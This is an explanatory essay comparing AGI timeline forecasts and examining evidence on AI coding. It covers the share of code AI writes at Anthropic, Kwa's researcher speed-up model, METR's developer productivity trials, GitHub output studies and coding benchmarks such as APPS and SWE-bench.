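Two of the project's later milestones indicate how much longer general ability might take. The Superhuman AI Researcher replaces the researchers as well as the coders. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the group's nearest equivalent to AGI, matches or beats the best experts in nearly all mental work. In August, Kokotajlo gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, which put his median for it roughly a year after his median for the AC.

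In November the whole group sharply revised its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Lifland's new date for AI replacing researchers was therefore more than two years earlier than his August date for AI replacing coders.

The main cause was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. METR's estimate is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters also published quickly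 and warned of possible errors in their modelling.

The August forecasts are conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecasts are conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasters also urge companies to slow down. If the industry took that advice and paused in early 2027, and no such AI appeared that year, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition had not been met.

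### Public forecasts and expert panels

Forecasts of general AI from larger groups also depend on the target. In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for its weaker question about general AI, with a displayed range of September 2026 to November 2029. For its stronger question, the median was 8 November 2030, with a displayed range of March 2028 to October 2036. Each question had at least 1,800 forecasters.

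A third question on the site is how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear. Its median was 28 months, which would put superintelligence around the start of 2030, before the median for the stronger AGI question. Combining the three dates therefore gives an implausible timeline, because a superintelligent system could probably pass a Turing test and assemble a model car, as the stronger question requires. Medians from different questions don't add up exactly, though, and only 357 people had answered this one.

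Changes in one question's forecast over time are easier to interpret because the criteria stay the same. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the stronger question was June 2033. Over the next year, it moved more than two and a half years earlier.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a much later date for a more demanding target. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the panel's median forecast was an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047.

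People can easily drop the condition when they repeat the date. Someone who accepted both of the experts' figures would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so their unconditional median would be later.

Predicting what panellists will agree on also differs from predicting what AI can do. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that presents the panel, welcomed a correction to a similar result. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a rapid-progress scenario. The institute had first reported this as a 23% probability of that scenario. But an expert could be certain that rapid progress would occur and still expect only 23% of their colleagues to acknowledge it.

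A lower bar produces a much earlier date. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) had experienced workers judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from an official US list of job tasks. It projects that, if recent trends continue, AI will complete most such tasks at "minimally sufficient quality" with 88–97% success by 2030. The sample included only tasks that a language model could attempt. The panel's target requires top-tenth performance in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the panel's 2050 date could still be right even if AI meets the 2030 projection.

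Past forecasting errors are another reason to doubt the late dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to expect the panel's near-term forecasts to be too slow. It is weaker evidence about 2050, because no one can yet score a forecast that far ahead.

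### Does automated coding soon bring AGI?

Many people who expect AI to take over programming also expect AGI soon after. Lifland explains in episode 50 of the AXRP podcast that, in AI 2027's scenario, superintelligence arrives about a year after AI automates coding. The argument for such a short gap depends on three claims: that coding limits the pace of AI research, that faster research would produce the abilities AI still lacks, and that neither research judgement nor computing power would hold that research back.

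#### Coding as a limit on research

Suppose researchers spend four weeks of a ten-week project writing code, two choosing experiments and interpreting the results, and four waiting for the experiments to run. If AI did all the coding instantly, the project would still take six weeks, so better coding alone could speed it up by a factor of at most about 1.7.

The AI Futures Project accepts this limit. In its model, better coding matters less as experiments run short of computing power. The claim is still partly right, since coding takes up researchers' time and more efficient code can free computing power for experiments. METR's estimate for Anthropic also suggests that AI is already speeding up research as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from coding rather than from AI's help with other parts of research.

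#### Supplying the missing abilities

Faster AI research won't necessarily produce AI that is good at everything, but Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, thinks it would. She expects automated research to produce systems that can learn new skills, including operating robots and manufacturing chips, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. If she is right, AI could quickly acquire abilities it lacked, even if nobody had trained it on them.

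The prediction depends on researchers solving the problem of learning. Kokotajlo has been unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current AI, but he finds it especially plausible that AI has difficulty learning continuously from experience and needs large amounts of data. If automated researchers overcame both limits, an Automated Coder could lead to AGI fairly soon. Otherwise, they might keep producing better AI programmers that still couldn't learn a new job.

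Data could also be slow to collect. Software gives quick feedback, but an AI that manages construction projects may have to wait months to find out whether a decision was good. Lifland guesses that accounting for data shortages would lengthen his timelines somewhat, especially if AI can't rely on data produced by other AI.

#### Judgement and computing power

An Automated Coder still needs someone to choose worthwhile experiments. According to the AI Futures Project, the time between an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research judgement already is, and how quickly that judgement improves. If AI learned to code and to choose experiments at about the same time, there might be almost no delay between the two milestones.

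After that, progress could speed up or slow down. Better AI finds better ideas, but each new idea may be harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of AI's abilities takes six months. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 27 months. If each takes 25% more time, the ten doublings take almost 17 years. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, superintelligence sometimes arrives within months of a Superhuman AI Researcher, and progress sometimes stalls until companies get more computing power.

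Astral Codex Ten says one of the biggest unknowns in its forecast is what happens when an AI company has far more research talent than computing power, which nobody has seen yet. The process could "fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical". The post also predicts a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028, close to many of the forecast dates for the Automated Coder. Lifland responds to this sort of objection by arguing that companies with abundant AI labour could choose research that needs fewer large experiments, and could also use AI to speed up chip production.

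#### How long the lag might be

In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the Automated Coder and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three years. His model alone gave 26% and 43%. He raised the three-year figure mainly because the model left out the automation of hardware and the wider economy. Superintelligence requires more capability than AGI, so AGI could come sooner.

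Most of these estimates are based on little data. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the numbers in its model come from evidence and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model's date for automation more than its estimate of how fast progress will be afterward.

Other researchers were more doubtful about a rapid transition, at least in 2023. Grace and colleagues asked them to suppose that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years later, and 60% after thirty years. Automated coding is a much earlier starting point than the one in that question. These answers are old, though, and the same respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was about as likely as not to be broadly correct.

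The evidence from November 2026 makes a short lag more plausible than it was a year earlier. If AI has already made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, AI labour must be speeding up research before coding is fully automated. The forecasters' separate methods mostly put the Superhuman AI Researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028, but several use data from or about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. These forecasts also cover only AI research, and extending them to law, medicine or running a factory still depends on the second claim, which has the least direct evidence.

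### Definitions and disagreement

Cotra argues that definitions matter more as the forecast date gets closer. For people who expect powerful AI within a few years, she writes, changing the definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast", meaning the length of the wait. Her own guesses vary by about this much. She expects AI research to reach adequacy, when AI can make some progress alone, within about two years. She expects parity, when AI matters more than people, in about four years and supremacy within about five.

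Part of the effect is simple arithmetic. Two extra years double a two-year wait but add only a tenth to a twenty-year one. But definitions can also make a large difference to distant forecasts, as the survey of AI researchers shows:

| Forecasters | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Later wait ÷ earlier wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task: 24 years | Every occupation: 93 years | 3.9 |
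| AI researchers, 2024 | Every task: 18 years | Every occupation: 74 years | 4.1 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weaker question: 10 months | Stronger question: 48 months | 4.7 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder: 15 months | Superhuman AI Researcher: about 28 months | 1.9 |

Sarma and colleagues agree that much apparent disagreement comes from different definitions and from confusing capability with use or effect. But they find that substantial disagreement remains when people share a definition. People who have similar training, work in the same organisation and see the same data often reach very different conclusions.

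The AI Futures Project's three forecasters, for example, work together and use the same model, and in August they all forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. Lifland's median wait was still 2.7 times as long as Kokotajlo's. That difference is larger than the one between Kokotajlo's dates for the two milestones in the table. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's 90% dates were 40 years apart.

Some of that disagreement may come from different readings of the same words. Lifland required a time horizon of 125 years, while Kokotajlo required one year. If time horizons double every four months, that difference alone would put their forecast dates more than two years apart. But a forecaster who thinks progress could stall for decades will still give a later date than one who doesn't, even if they agree on the definition.

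New evidence can move a forecast date as much as a change of definition can. Lifland's forecasts moved by more than two years between August and November 2026, mainly because of METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Since 2022, researchers' dates for AI that can do every task and for AI that can do every occupation have both moved earlier, as have the Metaculus dates. Sarma and colleagues consider this shared direction more reliable than any individual date.

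## Share of code and speed-up as measures of assistance

Companies often report the share of their code that AI writes because they can measure it. Forecasters usually care more about how much faster AI makes the people who use it. A high share implies little about speed, and even a forecast of the share is hard to settle. A prediction that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made in March 2025 illustrates both problems.

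### The 90% prediction

At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* on 10 March 2025, the interviewer asked Amodei how AI would affect jobs. He thought that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

He immediately added that the programmer "still needs to specify" what the app is for and how to design it, make it work with other people's code, and judge whether the design is secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as such tasks remained, but thought AI would eventually take them over too.

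The six months ended on 10 September 2025. That month The Information, a technology news site, ran a column titled *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*. Its reporters asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, though both figures are far below 90%. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs a software start-up, told the reporters he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of frontend code, the part of a website or app that users see. He thought the share was much lower for backend code.

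Amodei defended the prediction by applying it to his own company, Anthropic. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, and that people thought he had been wrong because it hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. He later told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

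Ryan Greenblatt examined this claim in October 2025, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He relied on Amodei's public statements and on private conversations with Anthropic employees. He believed that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but more like 50% across the company. The share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if the count included all code of any use, such as single-use scripts. Greenblatt concluded that the prediction had not come true, because people don't usually count such scripts when they talk about how much code an engineer has written.

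Greenblatt also estimated how wrong Amodei's prediction was. He took "three to six months" to imply a median of about four and a half months and roughly a 65% chance of success within six. He now expected the 90% to take nine to fifteen months, and guessed that a forecast of his own from March would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit. A forecaster scores one bit better than another by giving twice the probability to what actually happened. Amodei's implied chance of missing the six-month deadline was 35%, so Greenblatt would have had to put it somewhat above 70%. By this measure the prediction was an ordinary miss. Greenblatt was more concerned that Amodei had said the prediction came true and then backed away from that claim without clearly correcting the record.

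### Whose code, which code and who wrote it

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, which code counted, or how much a person could contribute to code that AI "wrote". Readers who answer those questions differently will reach different conclusions about his forecast from the autumn 2025 estimates.

| What the 90% refers to | Estimated share | Had it reached 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| All code that reaches production | 20–25% | No |
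| All code | About 40% | No |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% | No |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Closer to 90% than to 50% | Possibly |
| Code merged by some Anthropic teams | About 90% | Roughly |

Amodei was discussing jobs across the economy, which suggests he meant professional programming in general. Greenblatt applied the prediction only to Anthropic, as a charitable reading. A different reading might be more charitable, since AI could well write a larger share of the code at companies whose work consists of small variations on familiar patterns. On the other hand, Anthropic's staff had the easiest access to Claude and extra reasons to use it.

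The choice of which code to count matters just as much. A count of every line in the world would be easy to inflate, because a short script can generate millions of lines. Greenblatt's version for Redwood Research covers the sort of work that employees sometimes do or might otherwise have done. It leaves out code that AI models produce during their training, and probably one-off code that nobody merges. It includes work that people do only because AI has made it easy, such as building a web page to display experiment results.

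"Written by" is also ambiguous. Suppose AI drafts 100 lines and a programmer then changes 20 of them. AI wrote 100% of the code if drafting is enough, 80% if each line is credited to whoever last changed it, and 0% if only an untouched draft counts. Sonwalkar's estimate included AI drafts, while the JetBrains survey described earlier asked about code that agents had written entirely.

Amodei's prediction was about an amount of code, which is naturally measured in lines. Some critics thought it false whatever the figures were, because they considered lines the wrong measure of programming. This objection is weaker than Greenblatt's. Lines are a bad measure of productivity, or of how many programmers a company needs, but Amodei can't have meant 90% of the job, since he went on to list the work that programmers would still have to do. A listener could still have taken him to mean economically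 useful code, because the question was about employment. Even measured in lines, though, AI's share of the code merged at Anthropic was far short of 90% when the deadline passed.

### The company figures for 2026

By January 2026 the estimates for Anthropic were higher but still differed. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, put the company's share at "pretty much 100%", while a spokesperson put it at 70–90%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. Cherny said he hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. He had submitted 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude.

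Shares were much lower elsewhere. Microsoft's chief executive had put its figure at about 30% in April 2025, and Salesforce had given a similar one. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), an independent study in *Science*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated functions, which are short blocks of code that each do one job. It applied the classifier to more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers and estimated that AI wrote 29% of functions in the programming language Python in the United States.

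Greenblatt had urged Anthropic to publish its share officially and explain how it measured it. Anthropic partly explained its June 2026 figure of more than 80% of merged code. It calls the figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and because the remainder includes files that other software generated automatically. If 820 of every 1,000 merged lines came from Claude, 100 from automatic generators and 80 from people, Claude would have written 82% of all the lines but 91% of those written by Claude or a person. The published figure therefore isn't enough to tell whether the share had reached 90% by June, the end of the nine-to-fifteen-month range that Greenblatt expected.

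Amodei himself no longer claims much for the prediction. In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that it had come true "at least at some places" but was "a very weak criterion". He then listed progressively stronger ones:

- AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
- AI writes all of them.
- AI does 90% of software engineers' tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
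- AI does all of the tasks that engineers do today.
- Companies need 90% fewer software engineers.

Amodei said that even if AI did all the tasks engineers do today, it would not put them out of work, because they could move on to managing and other higher-level jobs. But he expects demand for engineers to fall by 90% eventually.

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he also said that the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That puts the deadline between July 2026 and January 2027. Counting lines of code can't show whether he was right, and "most" is as ambiguous here as it is in "most programming tasks".

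### A high share without replacement

The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much code a team produces. Suppose a programmer who used to write 100 lines a day now uses an AI that writes 90% of her code. If she still writes 100 lines herself, the total is 1,000 lines, ten times as much as before. If she writes only ten, the total is 100 lines and her output hasn't changed.

Knowing both the share and the total is more informative than knowing either alone. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of this, the other 20% would be 1.6 times as much as an engineer merged in a day in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to have written that much by hand, since some of them say they have stopped writing code. Much of the remainder is probably automatically generated code or Claude's work that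 wasn't attributed to it, so Claude's real share may be well above 80%.

Neither number measures how much work people did to get the code. Patel gave the example of compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions a computer can run. In that sense machines already write all software, but only after a person gives them a program to translate. Similarly, a company whose AI writes every line could still fail the parity test if its engineers specify and check all the work.

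The extra code may also have little value. Greenblatt guessed that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of very low-value code. A reader of the Redwood Research post found this surprising and expected at least a fourfold gain. The reader argued that good companies hold developers responsible for the code they commit, so quality would have to fall a long way for the gain to be that small. This objection is fair if "low value" means badly written, but a well-written tool that hardly anyone needs also has low value and can still pass review.

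Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though they didn't all agree. Anthropic also estimates that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Neither finding shows how much of the extra code was worth writing.

One practitioner interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) also said that AI was clearly doing something, but couldn't tell how much value it had added. The practitioner compared code volume to "a canary in a coal mine", useful as a warning but not as a target for employees. A developer who generates code quickly can look productive while leaving colleagues with more to review and maintain. Without a good measure of value, some teams looked at whether people finished earlier or had more free time, which the same practitioner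 called the "swimming-pool metric".

Code volume can also grow faster than other measures of activity. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) estimates how adopting coding agents affected software projects. In projects where an agent was the first AI tool, monthly lines added rose by 77% but commits by only 36%. Automated checks raised 18% more warnings about the code, and its measured complexity rose by 35%. Where developers already used AI in their code editors, lines and commits showed no clear change, but complexity rose by 43%.

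### From code output to speed-up

In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to calculate the *researcher speed-up* from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. This is the factor by which every researcher would have to work faster, at everything they do, to match the benefit of AI.

Because coding is only part of research, Kwa starts with a Cobb-Douglas function, the kind of formula that METR's timelines model applies to labour and computing power:

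Y = C^b × N^(1 − b)

Here Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else, such as thinking and planning experiments, and b is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Suppose AI helps only with code. N then stays the same while C becomes M times as large, and dividing the new output by the old leaves

speed-up = M^b

With M = 8 and b = 0.5, the speed-up is √8, or about 2.83. Each further increase in code adds less speed-up, because the rest of the research doesn't grow with it.

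The result depends heavily on b. Kwa used 0.5 because it was about the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is quite uncertain about it. The speed-up would be 1.9 if b were 0.3 and 4.3 if it were 0.7. Microsoft developers surveyed in 2024 spent about 11% of their week coding new features, so an eightfold increase in that code would give them a speed-up of 1.26.

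#### Code and other work as substitutes

The formula also assumes a particular *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. In Kwa's examples, the elasticity is near zero for left and right shoes, because more of one is useless without the other, and high for butter and margarine, because either will do. Cobb-Douglas sets it at 1. Kwa calculated what other values would imply if code output had risen eightfold and researchers divided their time sensibly.

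| Elasticity | Speed-up of coding itself | Time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The final column barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. If code is of little use without other work, researchers spend less time coding, which frees a lot of time for other work, but AI must have made coding enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour can explain the eightfold rise.

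Kwa points out that this is a mathematical coincidence. The effects cancel best when M is close to e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure is 8. If code output had risen 20 times instead, the same equations would give a researcher speed-up of 3.4 to 6.0 over the same range of elasticities. The estimate will therefore become less reliable if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

#### Wordy and barely useful code

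So far the calculation treats a new line of code as worth as much as an old one. Kwa considers several reasons why a new line might be worth less.

AI probably helps more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code, where mistakes do more harm. If the speed-up on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code (for example, a factor of 3 rather than 27), Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

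AI may also use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa calls the central estimate of 1.83 "sketchy" because few people took part and the models were older. Dividing the eightfold increase in code per person at Anthropic by 1.83 gives about 4.4, which lowers the researcher speed-up to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times its old level. Code per person then rose to 5.8 times that level in early 2026 and later to 8 times.

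Some code does something new but has little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between all of a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. He argues that if AI makes such code less than 25 times as fast to write, it should be worth at least 4% as much as core code that would take equally long by hand. Otherwise, researchers would do better to spend their time on the core code. This assumes that people use their time well, but Kwa accepts that they may write extra code because doing so with AI is fun.

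Kwa concludes that coding agents probably speed up researchers at Anthropic by a factor of more than 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. He adds that the speed-up could be higher, because the calculation counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made researchers' other work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Nate Rush, also at METR, thought a speed-up of 2 was plausible, but he thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of a single metric. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush wrote, real code output has risen only about 2.5 times. The formula then gives a speed-up of about 1.6. Rush also questioned which people the figure covers. Anthropic counts everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so the average can change if salespeople start coding or occasional contributors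 stop. Kwa thought this was unlikely to matter much.

Rush's objection is a good reason not to treat 2 as a lower bound on the speed-up. At b = 0.5, the speed-up drops below 2 once wordiness and low value together account for more than half of the code, and at b = 0.3 it is below 2 even without correcting for either. Anthropic has data that could narrow both uncertainties, including how its staff divide their time.

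#### Faster researchers and faster research

Because research also needs computing power, making researchers 2.83 times as fast speeds up research as a whole by less. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which overall progress is proportional to researcher speed-up^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power stays the same, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. To double the pace of research, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as fast.

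This distinction may explain why Kwa's estimate looks so much higher than Anthropic's own. In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI's effect on its overall rate of progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling, which is compatible with a researcher speed-up above 2. An overall figure of 1.77 is also close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast. The 1.7 came from a later METR estimate for Anthropic, so the agreement only modestly supports Kwa's calculation.

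Other figures for Anthropic are further apart. Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Amodei was probably describing the company's overall progress, while the staff were describing their own output. A forecast that "AI will double productivity at Anthropic by 2027" could therefore already be true by the staff's measure and still be false by Amodei's.

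### Trials of developer productivity

Anthropic expects that the true effect in March was somewhat lower than the poll suggested, partly because METR found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

The best-known evidence comes from a randomized trial, which assigns a treatment by chance. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers between February and June 2025 and paid them $150 an hour. The developers worked on mature open-source projects that averaged more than a million lines of code, and they had contributed to them for five years on average.

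Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported the time they spent, including time on changes that reviewers requested. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

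Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Expressed as speed-ups, they thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast but had actually worked 0.84 times as fast. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted that AI would cut the time by 39% and 38%, respectively.

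In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write instructions, wait for answers and review them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work on the tasks where they could use AI, so someone who measured only code output would have concluded that AI was helping, even though it slowed the work down.

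The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measurement of AI, because the models are more than a year old. Becker and colleagues also warned against applying the result to other settings. Developers who know a large project very well have less to gain from AI than people starting a new project or working in unfamiliar code. Earlier trials with set tasks had found that AI helped. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI cut the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Another trial found that AI made people 56% faster at writing a very simple web server, which probably resembles many examples in the models' training data.

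The finding that developers misjudged how much AI affected their speed has held up better than the finding that it slowed them down. But nobody knows how large the misjudgment is now, because developers have had another year of practice and the tools have changed a great deal.

#### Why the follow-up was hard to run

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. By then many developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, so the trial tended to miss the people who expected the most from AI. Those who took part often held back the tasks on which AI would help most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

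Other difficulties arose during the work. Some developers ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent was busy, and couldn't say how long a task had taken them. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Some produced work of a different quality with AI, for example by writing more tests or documentation.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
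|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Same trial's returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero effect. Taken at face value, the central estimates are speed-ups of 1.22 and 1.04, and the lower one is about the lowest speed-up Kokotajlo considers plausible today. METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because some developers and tasks were missing, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

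No alternative design avoids all of these problems. METR could run shorter, more intensive experiments and pay participants more. It could also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, which would stop them from choosing tasks with the random assignment in mind. But even more people might then refuse to take part, since some would have to work without AI for weeks. Such trials get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, so one may not be able to settle a question about speed-up in 2027.

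### From code to released software

Researchers can also study the work developers publish, which doesn't require asking anyone to give up AI. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated how their work changed after they adopted AI tools. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. As a check, they ran the same comparison for two coding tools that don't involve AI and found very small effects.

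The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work on their own.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step towards software that people can use. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to work that still depends on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next, which means that more of one adds little without more of the other. With that elasticity, if the two start out equally important, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

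These results challenge Kwa's method. For his formula to turn 17.3 times the code into 1.3 times the releases, b would have to be about 0.09 instead of 0.5. Kwa also argues that elasticities below 0.5 are implausible at Anthropic, because researchers who divided their time sensibly would not produce so much extra code if the elasticity were that low. The GitHub developers produced far more code without a matching rise in releases, so that argument may not hold.

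The comparison isn't exact. Releases are a crude measure, since one with ten new features counts the same as one with a single bug fix. Anthropic's engineers work full time under review, while many of the GitHub developers contribute only occasionally. Demirer and colleagues had no data on software that companies build for their own use, which is most of what Anthropic's researchers write. Their study is better evidence against using lines of code to measure finished software than for any particular speed-up at Anthropic.

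*Who is using AI to code?* likewise finds a small effect on output. Although AI wrote 29% of American Python functions, the paper estimates that AI raised developers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people use the new software. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has grown in Apple's and Google's app stores and in the store for Chrome browser extensions, but has changed little on SourceForge, a site for open-source downloads. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and a growing share of them did not attract even a modest number of users. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The data can't yet show which explanation is right.

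## Coding benchmarks as resolution criteria

Benchmarks are much more convenient for forecasting questions than records of AI-written code or trials of speed-up. Most of those records belong to companies that publish only what they choose, and the trials take months to run. A benchmark score is a public number that an administrator can compare with a threshold well within the 15 minutes that Metaculus allows. "Will a model score at least 90% on this test before 2028?" also comes far closer to passing the clairvoyance test than "Will AI do most programming?"

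A forecasting question that resolves on a benchmark score works only if someone keeps running the benchmark and the benchmark marks answers correctly. Even then, a high score may not mean that AI can do the corresponding work for an employer.

### APPS

APPS, released in 2021, contains 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practise and compete, divided into introductory, interview and competition levels. Each problem describes a short program, and the AI's answer is run on inputs with known correct outputs. Under strict scoring, the program must produce the correct output for every input. Metaculus counts only the first program the AI submits.

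The stronger Metaculus question about AGI requires 90% on the interview problems, but it is unclear who would report that figure. A separate Metaculus question asked for the best score on the easiest level in each year from 2022 to 2025. By November 2025, Metaculus had entered results for only two of those years, 7.08% and 54.5%. The other two had only forecasts, with medians of 73.4% and 84.2%, although at least one of those years had ended ten months earlier.

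Recent APPS scores for leading models seem to be scarce, probably because AI companies moved on to tests that use whole codebases. A 2026 model might well pass 90% of the interview problems. But if nobody runs the test, one part of a major AGI forecast could stay unresolved for lack of interest in an old benchmark rather than because of any limit on what AI can do. The problems are public, so an outsider could run them cheaply, but the solutions are public too, and a model may have seen them in training.

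### How SWE-bench grades a task

SWE-bench tests whether AI can change existing software. Each task comes from an issue (a reported bug or requested change) that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix, but doesn't see the tests used to grade its work. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the model has resolved the issue. Others already pass and are used to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes.

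Some of the original tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three people looking at each. The 500 tasks that passed became SWE-bench Verified, and AI companies routinely reported scores on it when they released a model.

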